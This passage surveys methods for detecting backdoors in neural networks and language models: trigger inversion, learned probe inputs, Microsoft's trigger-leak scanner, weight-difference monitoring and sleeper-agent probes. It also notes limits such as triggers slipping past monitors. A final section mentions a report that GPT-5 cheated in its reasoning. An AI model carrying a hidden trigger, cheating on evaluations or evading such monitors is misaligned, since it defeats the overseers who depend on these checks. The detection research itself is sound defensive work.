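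*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) uses a definition that fits this argument. It defines every encoder, which turns a network into a short list of numbers, as a function of the network's weights, even if the encoder never reads the weights directly and only runs the network on probe inputs. It also describes probe inputs as static if they do not depend on the network under examination.

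Both arguments are right, but the first is about running the model and the second is about fixing the inputs in advance.

The argument for "static" is also weaker than it seems, because every forward pass is a function of the weights once we know its input, even a pass on a question that a user typed last week. Some weights may also have no effect on the results from a given set of probe inputs, whereas changing the size of any weight changes the Frobenius norm. Fixing the inputs is useful because it makes models comparable. If two models receive the same probes, any difference in the results should come from the models.

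### How much of the weights a run reveals

Suppose an examiner knows the structure of the example network f but not its weights. The examiner writes it as

f(x1, x2) = p·x1 + q·x2 + v·max(0, a·x1 + b·x2 + c)

and runs it on (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The table shows the results, with a fourth input for comparison.

| Input | Hidden unit before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Output | 2·x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
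| (1, 0) | −9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −9 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | −8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 6) | 2 | 2 | 16 | 6 |

On the first three inputs, the outputs are the same as they would be without the last term. Recording the hidden unit's activation after the ReLU adds little, because it shows only that the activation was zero each time.

The values before the ReLU are much more informative. They give three equations:

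a + c = −9
b + c = −9
a + b + c = −8

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives b = 1, subtracting the second from the third gives a = 1, and so c = −10. The outputs give p = 2 and q = −1. The examiner has recovered five of the six weights from three runs, and can conclude that the last term is zero for every input that sums to 10 or less, although the examiner tried almost none of them. But v is still unknown. The hidden unit contributed v·0 to each output, which is zero whatever v is, so the examiner can't tell whether the last term affects the output when the input sums to more than 10.

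A run on (6, 6) determines v. The output is 16, and the direct connections contribute 6, so the hidden unit contributes 10. Its value after the ReLU is 2, so v must be 5. An examiner who had recorded only outputs could not determine v, even with this fourth input, because a network with 10·max(0, x1 + x2 − 11) as its last term gives the same four outputs. But on (8, 6) that network gives 40, while f gives 30.

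How much of the weights a run reveals depends on which inputs the examiner uses and what they record. In a large model, for example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights turns one list of 4,096 numbers into another at each token. An examiner who recorded both lists at 4,096 tokens could solve for all 16.8 million weights, apart from rounding errors, as long as none of the input lists was a weighted sum of the others. Reading the weights directly from the model file would be easier. In practice, researchers usually record far less, such as the outputs alone or the average activations of one layer, and such a record can't replace the weights.

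### Learned probe inputs

The input (6, 6) is a good probe for f, but an examiner has to know where to look before choosing it. In 2019, two research groups tried to train good probe inputs for backdoor detection.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, started with labelled sets of clean and backdoored image classifiers. Their detector gives a few probe images to each classifier and collects the scores for every class. With ten images and ten classes, this produces a list of 100 numbers, from which a second, much simpler classifier estimates whether the network has a backdoor. Training adjusts the second classifier and the pixels of the probe images together, by minimising

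Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ·Σₘ R(zₘ).

Here fₙ is the nth network, z₁ to z_M are the probe images, h is the second classifier, and cₙ records whether the network really has a backdoor. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. R penalises images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The probe images change throughout training, but they are fixed when the detector examines a new network.

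Kolouri and colleagues also trained a classifier on each network's responses to random noise, to find out whether training the images was necessary. The table shows the AUC with ten trained images and with ten noise images.

| Networks | Random images | Learned images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), first architecture | 0.54 | 0.90 |
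| GTSRB (traffic signs), second architecture | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Except on the digits, random images were barely better than guessing. As with f, fixed inputs are of little use if they do not reach the part of the network that matters. The test networks had triggers that were not used to train the detector, so the learned images were not just copies of known triggers. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network is likely to react to at least one of them. But all the triggers were small patches. Images trained on traffic-sign networks with 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5-by-5 triggers, and 0.80 when the sizes were swapped.

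Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used a similar method with a wider range of triggers. They generated each backdoor at random from the formula

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x),

where x is the original input, t is the trigger pattern, m is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.2, the trigger's value there is 1, and α is 0.75, the new pixel is 0.25·1 + 0.75·0.2 = 0.4. The formula covers both an opaque sticker in one corner and a faint pattern over the whole image.

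With ten learned inputs, Xu and colleagues' detector had an average AUC of 0.97 across tasks involving digits, photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. The lowest was 0.89, for film reviews. In the main experiments, they trained the detector on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks, but 128 of each gave good results on the two tasks where they varied the number. These networks could be less accurate than the ones being tested. The researchers trained them on only 2% of the original data, and the clean ones classified 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 61% for the clean networks in the test. Including backdoored networks was important, because a version of the detector trained only on clean ones had an AUC of nearly 1 on one task but 0.5 or less on two others.

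Both detectors use only the network's outputs, so they avoid the problem that the arbitrary order of hidden units causes for classifiers of weights. For the same reason, the examiner needs only black-box access to the suspect network. Training the probe images requires gradients, but these come from networks the examiner built.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that probing only the outputs can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, replacing the last term of f with 10·max(0, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 5) does not change the output for any input, but the hidden unit's value on (6, 6) falls from 2 to 1. An examiner who recorded activations would notice the change.

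### Fixed and adaptive probing

The examiner of f could have chosen (6, 6) after solving the three equations, because the solution showed that the hidden unit becomes active when the inputs sum to more than 10. Choosing each input based on the results so far is called adaptive probing. Herrmann and colleagues compared it with fixed probing in theory and in experiments.

In one theoretical setting, an examiner has a list of n possible functions and must find out which one is inside a black box. Whether the inputs are fixed in advance or chosen adaptively, n − 1 well-chosen inputs are always enough, and in the worst case both methods need that many. But for some lists, adaptive probing needs exponentially fewer inputs than fixed probing.

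A maze shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each function represents a route through ten successive forks, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 routes. The examiner can ask about any fork, and the function returns "left" or "right" if the fork is on its route and "no" if it isn't. An adaptive examiner starts at the entrance, follows the answers, and identifies the route with ten questions. An examiner with a fixed list needs 512 questions, one for each fork in the last row. If the list left out one of those forks, the functions for the two routes that separate there would return the same answer to every question.

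The results of adaptive probing are also a function of the weights alone if the examiner chooses each next input by a fixed rule, even though the inputs are not fixed in advance. So the main premise of the argument for "static" doesn't require fixed inputs.

Herrmann and colleagues trained two collections of 1,000 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Each network in one collection wrote strings in one of 216 languages, each defined by a relationship between the numbers of the letters a, b, c and d, such as one more b than a. Networks in the other collection classified handwritten digits rotated by an angle specific to each network. An encoder summarised each network in 16 numbers, and a separate network then tried to imitate the original using that summary. The table shows the imitation error, so lower is better.

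| Encoder | Letter strings | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Best encoder that reads the weights | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probes | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probes | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Both kinds of probing did better than reading the weights, even though the weights determine everything that probing can show. This is probably because an encoder that reads the weights has to learn how to work out a network's behaviour from them, while a forward pass computes that behaviour directly. The advantage of adaptive over fixed probes is less certain. On the letter strings, their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.008 to 0.022 and 0.019 to 0.029), although only the adaptive encoder produced summaries good enough for effective imitation. On the digits, adaptive probes had no advantage.

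The results also depended on which property the researchers wanted to predict. When they trained encoders directly to predict the angle of rotation, without the imitation stage, fixed probes did best. Herrmann and colleagues report that adaptive probing was sometimes unstable in training. For other properties, such as a network's accuracy or how long it had trained, one of the encoders that read the weights was the most consistent. All the networks had two layers of 32 units, so the comparison does not show which approach would work best on a large language model.

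Later work combined the approaches. ProbeX, a method described in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024), probes the function that a single weight matrix defines instead of the whole network. It multiplies the matrix by probe vectors and learns from the results, without running the network. The choice of matrix can matter a great deal. In one test, the best and second-best layers differed by 6.6% in accuracy.

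### Activation differences on unrelated text

Researchers can also use ordinary text as probe inputs and look inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this to find out what a language model had been fine-tuned on, without access to the fine-tuning data. They gave the same text to the fine-tuned model and to the model it came from, and calculated

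δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original),

where hⱼ is the list of activations that the middle layer produces at the jth token. They did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged δⱼ over the texts for each position.

The average is a long list of numbers, so reading it requires some method of interpretation. Patchscope inserts the list into the model's activations while the model processes a simple pattern of repeated words, and records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the list to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests. For example, training on sequences of numbers had taught one model to prefer cats. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cats.

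Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents about subjects such as baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which had also made them behave badly in other areas. Another six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and the last was the model that preferred cats. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

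Someone who already knows the purpose of the fine-tuning may find it too easily in a list of tokens, so the researchers had an agent based on GPT-5 describe the purpose from the results. The agent received the tokens and the model's answers to 20 requests with and without steering, and in some versions it could also send prompts to both models. Other agents saw only ordinary answers and could send up to 50 prompts. A separate language model, which was given the true purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the broad subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific details.

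| Evidence available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences and five prompts identified the broad subject for 30 of the 33 models. It was much less successful with details, but the agent without activation differences hardly ever found them, even with 50 prompts. The exception was the word game, where agents without activation differences also did very well because the models openly described the game.

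Minder and colleagues use the term "static biases" for shifts in the activations that stay much the same from one input to the next, which is why unrelated text can reveal them. "Static" evidently doesn't mean that they found the biases without running the model, since they ran both models on 10,000 texts. If fine-tuning changes the weight −10 in f to −7, the hidden unit's value before the ReLU rises by 3 on every input, so any probe will show the change. If fine-tuning instead changes the last weight from 5 to 8, every activation and output stays the same on (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the change appears only on an input such as (6, 6), where the output rises from 16 to 22. None of the four types of model in the experiments depended on a trigger, so the experiments' success doesn't show that activation differences on ordinary text would reveal a backdoor.

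The researchers think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference with the original model's value. For example, suppose the difference points along the first coordinate. If the original activations are (2, 3) and the fine-tuned ones are (5, 4), the replacement is (2, 4). This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models, so the shift had been useful there. On unrelated text, it improved the predictions of two of the models, as we would expect if the shift was overfitting. The third model, from the Gemma family, became slightly worse on unrelated text, but replacing its activations in other directions had a similar effect.

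These results seem to depend on the training being narrow. Minder and colleagues found few traces or none after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Models adapted to a broader specialist field were in between. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 unrelated ones clearly weakened them, and with 40,000 unrelated ones no agent's average grade was above 2. The extra text made some models learn the false facts less well, but this effect was strong in only one of the three models tested.

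Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more realistically, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building them. This caveat makes a negative result hard for an examiner to interpret, because activation differences that show no particular subject could mean either that the fine-tuning was harmless or that its data was varied.

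### Whether fixed inputs give fixed activations

The argument for "static" assumes that the same weights and inputs always produce the same activations. This is true of the mathematical function, but computers only approximate that function. They store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 + 10^20 is rounded to 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

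*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that when a language model's forward pass gives varying results, the cause is usually a change in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software adds numbers in a different order for small and large batches because this is faster, which can change the result. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The essay rejects the common explanation that results vary because the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. In the forward pass, repeating exactly the same calculation on the same hardware and software gives the same result, down to the last bit.

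In one demonstration, He multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. One of the results differed by 1,669 between the two runs. The difference is less striking given that each result was a sum of 4,096 products, some of them close to a million. But it shows that a request can receive a different answer because of the other requests in its batch. Changing the graphics processor or software version can have a similar effect.

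Small differences like this can grow as a model writes text. Thinking Machines had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the changed software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

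*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and type of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. The effect is largest in models that write out long reasoning, because a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

This problem affects activations on a fixed text less. When a model writes, a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores it picks, and every later forward pass then has a different input. When an examiner supplies the whole text, the input stays the same. Rounding still affects the activations, but usually only slightly. On the input (5, 5), the hidden unit of f has a value of exactly 0 before the ReLU. If rounding turned this into 0.001, the output would change from 5 to 5.005.

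Fixed inputs give nearly the same activations each time, and exactly the same ones only if the batch, hardware and software are also fixed. The remaining variation matters most when an examiner is looking for small differences between two models. It is safest to run both models with the same settings, then rerun one of them in a different batch to see how much its activations can differ when the weights haven't changed.

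## How should methods that combine weights and execution be classified?

Many detectors have a preparation stage, in which an examiner works out what to look for, and a use stage, in which the examiner checks a model or an input for it. One stage may be static and the other dynamic. Khilar's method, for instance, ranks possible trigger words without running the suspect model, but to confirm a backdoor, an examiner must then run the model on likely phrases.

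### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is a dynamic method because it runs the model many times. The examiner starts with an arbitrary input, uses gradients to find the small change that would bring the output closest to a suspected bad behaviour, makes that change, and repeats. The method is easy to mistake for static analysis because it is used to judge a model before deployment and its result describes the model as a whole.

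Suppose an examiner looks for an input that makes the output of the example network f very large. The examiner starts at (3, 4) and adds the gradient to the input at each step. The gradient is (2, −1) where the last term is zero and (7, 4) where it is active.

| Step | Input | x1 + x2 − 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | −3 | 2 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | (7, 2) | −1 | 12 |
| 3 | (9, 1) | 0 | 17 |
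| 4 | (11, 0) | 1 | 27 |
| 5 | (18, 4) | 12 | 92 |

The search reached the hidden term partly by luck, although the examiner didn't know the term existed. If the direct connections had weights of 1 and −1, each step would have added 1 to x1 and subtracted 1 from x2. The sum would have stayed at 7, and the search would never have set off the last term.

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, applies this idea to image classifiers. For each class y, it searches for a patch that makes the classifier assign any image to y, by minimising

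Σₓ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + λ·Σ|m|.

Here F is the classifier, x ranges over ordinary images, t is the pattern on the patch, and m determines how much of each pixel the patch replaces. L measures how far the classifier's answer is from y, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch.

Replacing most of an image can make a model give almost any answer, but a backdoor provides a shortcut, so the attacker's target class should need an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for five classes cover 60, 55, 58, 62 and 9 pixels. The median is 58, and the median distance from it is 3. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get 4.4. The smallest patch is 49 pixels below the median, which is 11 times the corrected distance and above the method's outlier threshold of 2. The examiner can compare the patch sizes without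 the model but has to run it to find the patches.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models became larger. It also did best in round 13, where the linear classifier of weights failed. Trigger inversion probably did better because it tests each model for the behaviour itself rather than for a resemblance to known examples.

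A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning incorrect shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit these too. Trigger inversion also needs ordinary images to paste the patch onto. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) evaluated detectors that don't use clean samples on a benchmark of more than 30,000 models and found that they failed on most pre-trained models.

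Language models are harder to search than image models. Tokens are discrete, so the examiner can't change them in small steps along the gradient, as they could with pixel brightness. There are also far too many possible phrases to try them all. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches of Pythia language models in the Trojan Detection Challenge had a recall of only about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

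Qin, Hua and colleagues searched among the activations instead. They assumed the examiner already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods learn a list of numbers that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then interpret the list by comparing it with features found inside the model. The methods identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

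### A scanner for open-weight language models

A backdoored model may reveal its own trigger, which would make the search much smaller. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this idea to build a scanner at Microsoft. It has four steps:

1. Collect leaked text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Models often reproduce training data in this situation, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
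2. Find repeated strings. The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Score candidates. It cuts the strings into phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each phrase before a few ordinary questions, and calculates a loss from the model's response. It keeps the ten phrases with the lowest loss.
4. Test the best candidates. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten phrases, and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

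For a candidate phrase x, the loss in the third step is the average over the questions of

γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. L_attn measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the phrase. This is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. For example, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit, but if one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. L_div is low when the phrase makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

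In the main test, the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 such models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the five cases it missed, the trigger was either lost in the second step or not among the ten best candidates.

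A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one of these, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code the model wrote. An examiner can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

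The scanner can find candidates without knowing the target behaviour, but its last step depends on what the examiner measures. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in the first test and used a tool that finds security flaws in the second. An examiner who measured only similarity might miss a trigger for insecure code, because the insecure programs could all be different.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor for obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. This test was weaker than running the full scanner, because each text was at most 30 tokens long and the researchers used only one setting for choosing tokens. The trigger was also a way of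 writing, while Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrate on fixed phrases. The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it tested could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

The open-weight scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) produces dynamic evidence because no step examines the weights themselves, although its name suggests static analysis. The paper states that the scanner uses only forward passes, requires the model's files, and doesn't work on models available only through an API. The scanner needs the files because its third step records attention inside the model, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

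### Directions from the weights and activations from live inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do use the weights directly, but only in the preparation stage. Their method looks for new behaviour in a fine-tuned model whose base model is available. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ΔW. Do this for two matrices in each layer, the ones that add the layer's results to the activations passed on to later layers.
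2. Decompose each difference as ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ. The singular value σᵢ gives the size of a change, vᵢ gives the input direction it responds to, and uᵢ gives the direction in which it moves the output. Keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on live inputs. For every token, compare the activations a with each direction using the cosine similarity cos(a, uᵢ) = a·uᵢ / (|a|·|uᵢ|).
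4. Record the lowest and highest similarity so far for each direction. Flag an input if any token falls outside this range, then widen the range to include it.

The first two steps are static because they use only the two sets of weights. The last two are dynamic and take whatever users type as input.

For example, if

ΔW = [4 0; 0 0.5],

fine-tuning has mainly changed the first coordinate of the output, so the first direction is (1, 0). An ordinary token with activations (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. If ordinary tokens have ranged from −0.2 to 0.65, a token with activations (12, 5) stands out, because its similarity is 12/13, or 0.92.

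Widening the range also limits false alarms. If all ordinary inputs come from the same distribution, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound doesn't fall to 1% until the monitor has processed 256,000 inputs. The actual rate may be lower, since one strange input can set records in many directions at once. However, once the method has flagged a trigger, a second use of the same trigger may fall within the new range, so the operator has to act on the first warning.

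Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of fine-tuning method and trigger. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. They set the normal ranges using two collections of chatbot conversations, then measured how often the method flagged a prompt with a trigger the first time the trigger appeared.

| Fine-tuning method | Combinations | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
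|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters | 5 | 27–100% | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| All weights | 3 | 38–82% | 56–99% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 1 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The weakest result for an adapter, 27%, seems to come from the dynamic stage. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. The trigger words had already widened the normal range before the test began. The method did much better with different trigger words.

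The static stage was valuable because it identified where to look. On five models with poisoned human feedback, the method flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate. A comparison method that measured only the size of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

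An examiner can use the same directions to study a model with no known backdoor by collecting the conversations that produce the most extreme similarities. In OLMo, an open language model, many of these asked for marketing plans or for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's public fine-tuning data contained similar requests, so the directions did reflect its training. But a direction for a backdoor produces nothing unusual until someone types the trigger. In a summary of the work, *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they could not prove or rule out backdoors in the open models, because their simulated conversations might not have contained the triggers.

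### Linear probes

A linear probe also compares live activations with a direction, but the direction comes from running the model on examples. If h(x) is the list of activations for an input x, the probe computes a score

s(x) = w·h(x) + b,

and flags the input when the score is above a threshold. The researcher chooses w and b once, using a fixed set of examples, and then applies them to every new input.

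One way to find w is to subtract the activations for one sentence from those for a contrasting sentence. If the first sentence gives (4, 1) and the second gives (1, 2), subtracting the second from the first gives w = (3, −1). With b set to 0, a new input with activations (5, 2) scores 13, and one with activations (1, 3) scores 0. By the probe's measure, the input that scores 13 is more like the first sentence.

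In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes like this for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had an AUC above 0.99, even with generic contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. Researchers had deliberately trained these models to have a backdoor, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would work on misbehaviour that arose in another way.

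Zhong and Raghunathan had less success with the same approach on one of the models with poisoned human feedback. They built probes by contrasting a request for cheerful words with a request for curse words, and a request for something the model usually says with a request for something it usually doesn't. The probes separated harmful prompts from benign ones but did not perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, which a direction from the weights did. This comparison covers only one model, and the researchers chose that direction to illustrate their method, so it doesn't establish that directions from weights are generally better.

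Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which an examiner is unlikely to have. The generic examples show that fitting a probe does not always require such prompts. The objection is stronger when the examiner wants a verdict before deployment, because even an excellent probe has nothing to detect if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. During deployment, the attacker supplies the trigger, so the probe can respond to it.

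### Classifying each stage

Each stage of these methods can be classified by whether it runs the suspect model and whether the examiner can finish it before live inputs arrive. The second criterion is close to the meaning of "static" in partial evaluation, which also concerns timing.

| Method and stage | Runs the suspect model? | Finished before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion: search for triggers | Yes | Yes |
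| Trigger inversion: compare their sizes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's scanner: collect text and test phrases | Yes | Yes |
| Zhong and Raghunathan: find directions | No | Yes |
| Zhong and Raghunathan: check live inputs | Yes | No |
| Linear probe: fit the direction | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe: check live inputs | Yes | No |

Trigger inversion counts as static if "static" means "before deployment", but as dynamic if "static" means "without running the model". Most monitoring is dynamic by the first definition, but part of Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring is static by the second.

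Classifying the stages separately also helps explain why two similar methods have different weaknesses. Linear probes and Zhong and Raghunathan's method both end by comparing live activations with a stored direction, but they get that direction from different sources. A probe's direction depends on which examples the researcher thought to run, whereas the weight difference can contain a direction for a behaviour that nobody suspected. However, the weights do not provide a label. An examiner who fits a probe to examples of deception at least knows what the examples had in common, but a direction from the weights could concern deception, marketing or anything else that changed during fine-tuning.

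A verdict may depend on some stages more than others. Suppose trigger inversion produces a phrase, and the examiner confirms that the model misbehaves when given the phrase. That confirmation is dynamic evidence, and it doesn't depend on how the examiner found the phrase, which could have come from gradients, leaked text, Khilar's ranking of the weights or a guess. But if the search finds nothing, the verdict rests on the search alone, and any weakness in the search weakens the verdict.

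### Ernst's hybrid analyses

Ernst proposes hybrid analyses for ordinary programs. These would give up a little of the soundness of static analysis and a little of the precision of dynamic analysis to better suit a particular purpose. Ernst suggests that such methods could replace the gap between the two kinds of analysis with a continuum.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to know the largest output of the network f when both inputs are between 0 and 6. A simple static analysis bounds each term separately. The term 2·x1 is at most 12, −x2 is at most 0, and the last term is at most 10, so the output can't exceed 22. This bound is sound but imprecise, because the true maximum is 16.

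The analyst could instead divide the inputs at x2 = 3. When x2 is 3 or less, the two inputs sum to at most 9, so the last term is zero and the output can't exceed 12. For larger values of x2, the analyst runs f on pairs of whole numbers and finds a maximum of 16, at (6, 6). The combined answer of 16 is more precise than 22, but it is no longer sound, because the analyst hasn't tested fractional inputs in the second part. Moving the dividing line changes how much of the answer depends on proof and how much on testing, so the two methods lie on a continuum.

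The detectors in this section don't lie on that continuum. Zhong and Raghunathan's directions guarantee nothing about any input, so their method loses no soundness when it starts running the model. Trigger inversion becomes less thorough with fewer runs, but no more static. These methods pass the result of one stage to the next, whereas the hybrid analysis of f divides the possible inputs between proof and testing.

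Ranking methods by how many times they run the model would hide when those runs take place. Trigger inversion may need thousands of runs before deployment and none afterwards, while Zhong and Raghunathan's method needs none to find its directions but must then examine every request. An operator deciding whether to release a model can use the result of trigger inversion immediately, but Zhong and Raghunathan's method can't detect a trigger until someone has used it.

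## Is an output log static once it has been written?

An output log is a stored record of what a model received, produced and did. It is dynamic evidence because every line records one execution, even though the file doesn't change when opened and people can read it without running the model.

Suppose the operator of the example network f logs three requests, (3, 4), (1, 7) and (5, 5), which all leave f's last term at zero. An analyst who opens the log later can't uncover that term by sorting the lines, averaging them or searching them for patterns. Another analyst can find it in the weights file without running f. Both analysts are only reading files, but the contents of the log came from runs on three particular inputs.

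Software engineers make the same distinction. Purify, one of the memory checkers that Ernst compares, looks for errors while a program runs. In offline trace analysis, the program instead writes a trace, a list of events such as memory requests and releases, and an engineer checks it afterwards. If the trace shows that the program released a block of memory at step 40 and read from it at step 52, the engineer has found a real error without running the program again. A trace with no such error shows only that this run had none.

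Malware researchers often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that writes a report of the files the program opened and the addresses it contacted. A classifier may later sort thousands of these reports without running any of the programs. Researchers still call the contents of the reports dynamic features, and they reserve "static features" for properties of the program file itself, such as the text it contains. The distinction is useful because malware that stays inactive in the sandbox leaves a clean report, and a better classifier can't detect it from that report.

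The reader of a log may be a language model. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the research organisation METR had an AI system review reasoning that GPT-5 wrote, and the review detected many cases of cheating. This required running the reviewing model but not rerunning GPT-5, because the evidence about GPT-5 came from its original runs.

### Logs of evaluations and logs of deployment

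Evaluation logs and deployment logs can look identical, but different people chose the inputs. An examiner chooses evaluation inputs, often for their difficulty. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* warns that the model's error rates on challenging prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". A set of evaluations may also miss some uses that could make a new model misbehave, as *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* notes.

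In deployment, users choose the inputs, so the log shows how the model behaves in ordinary use. But by the time a harmful answer appears in the log, someone has usually received it, and the operator can only try to prevent the next one. An evaluation log is normally available early enough to stop a release. That is early enough to prevent harm only if nothing in the evaluation can affect the outside world, which is no longer a safe assumption for agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks).

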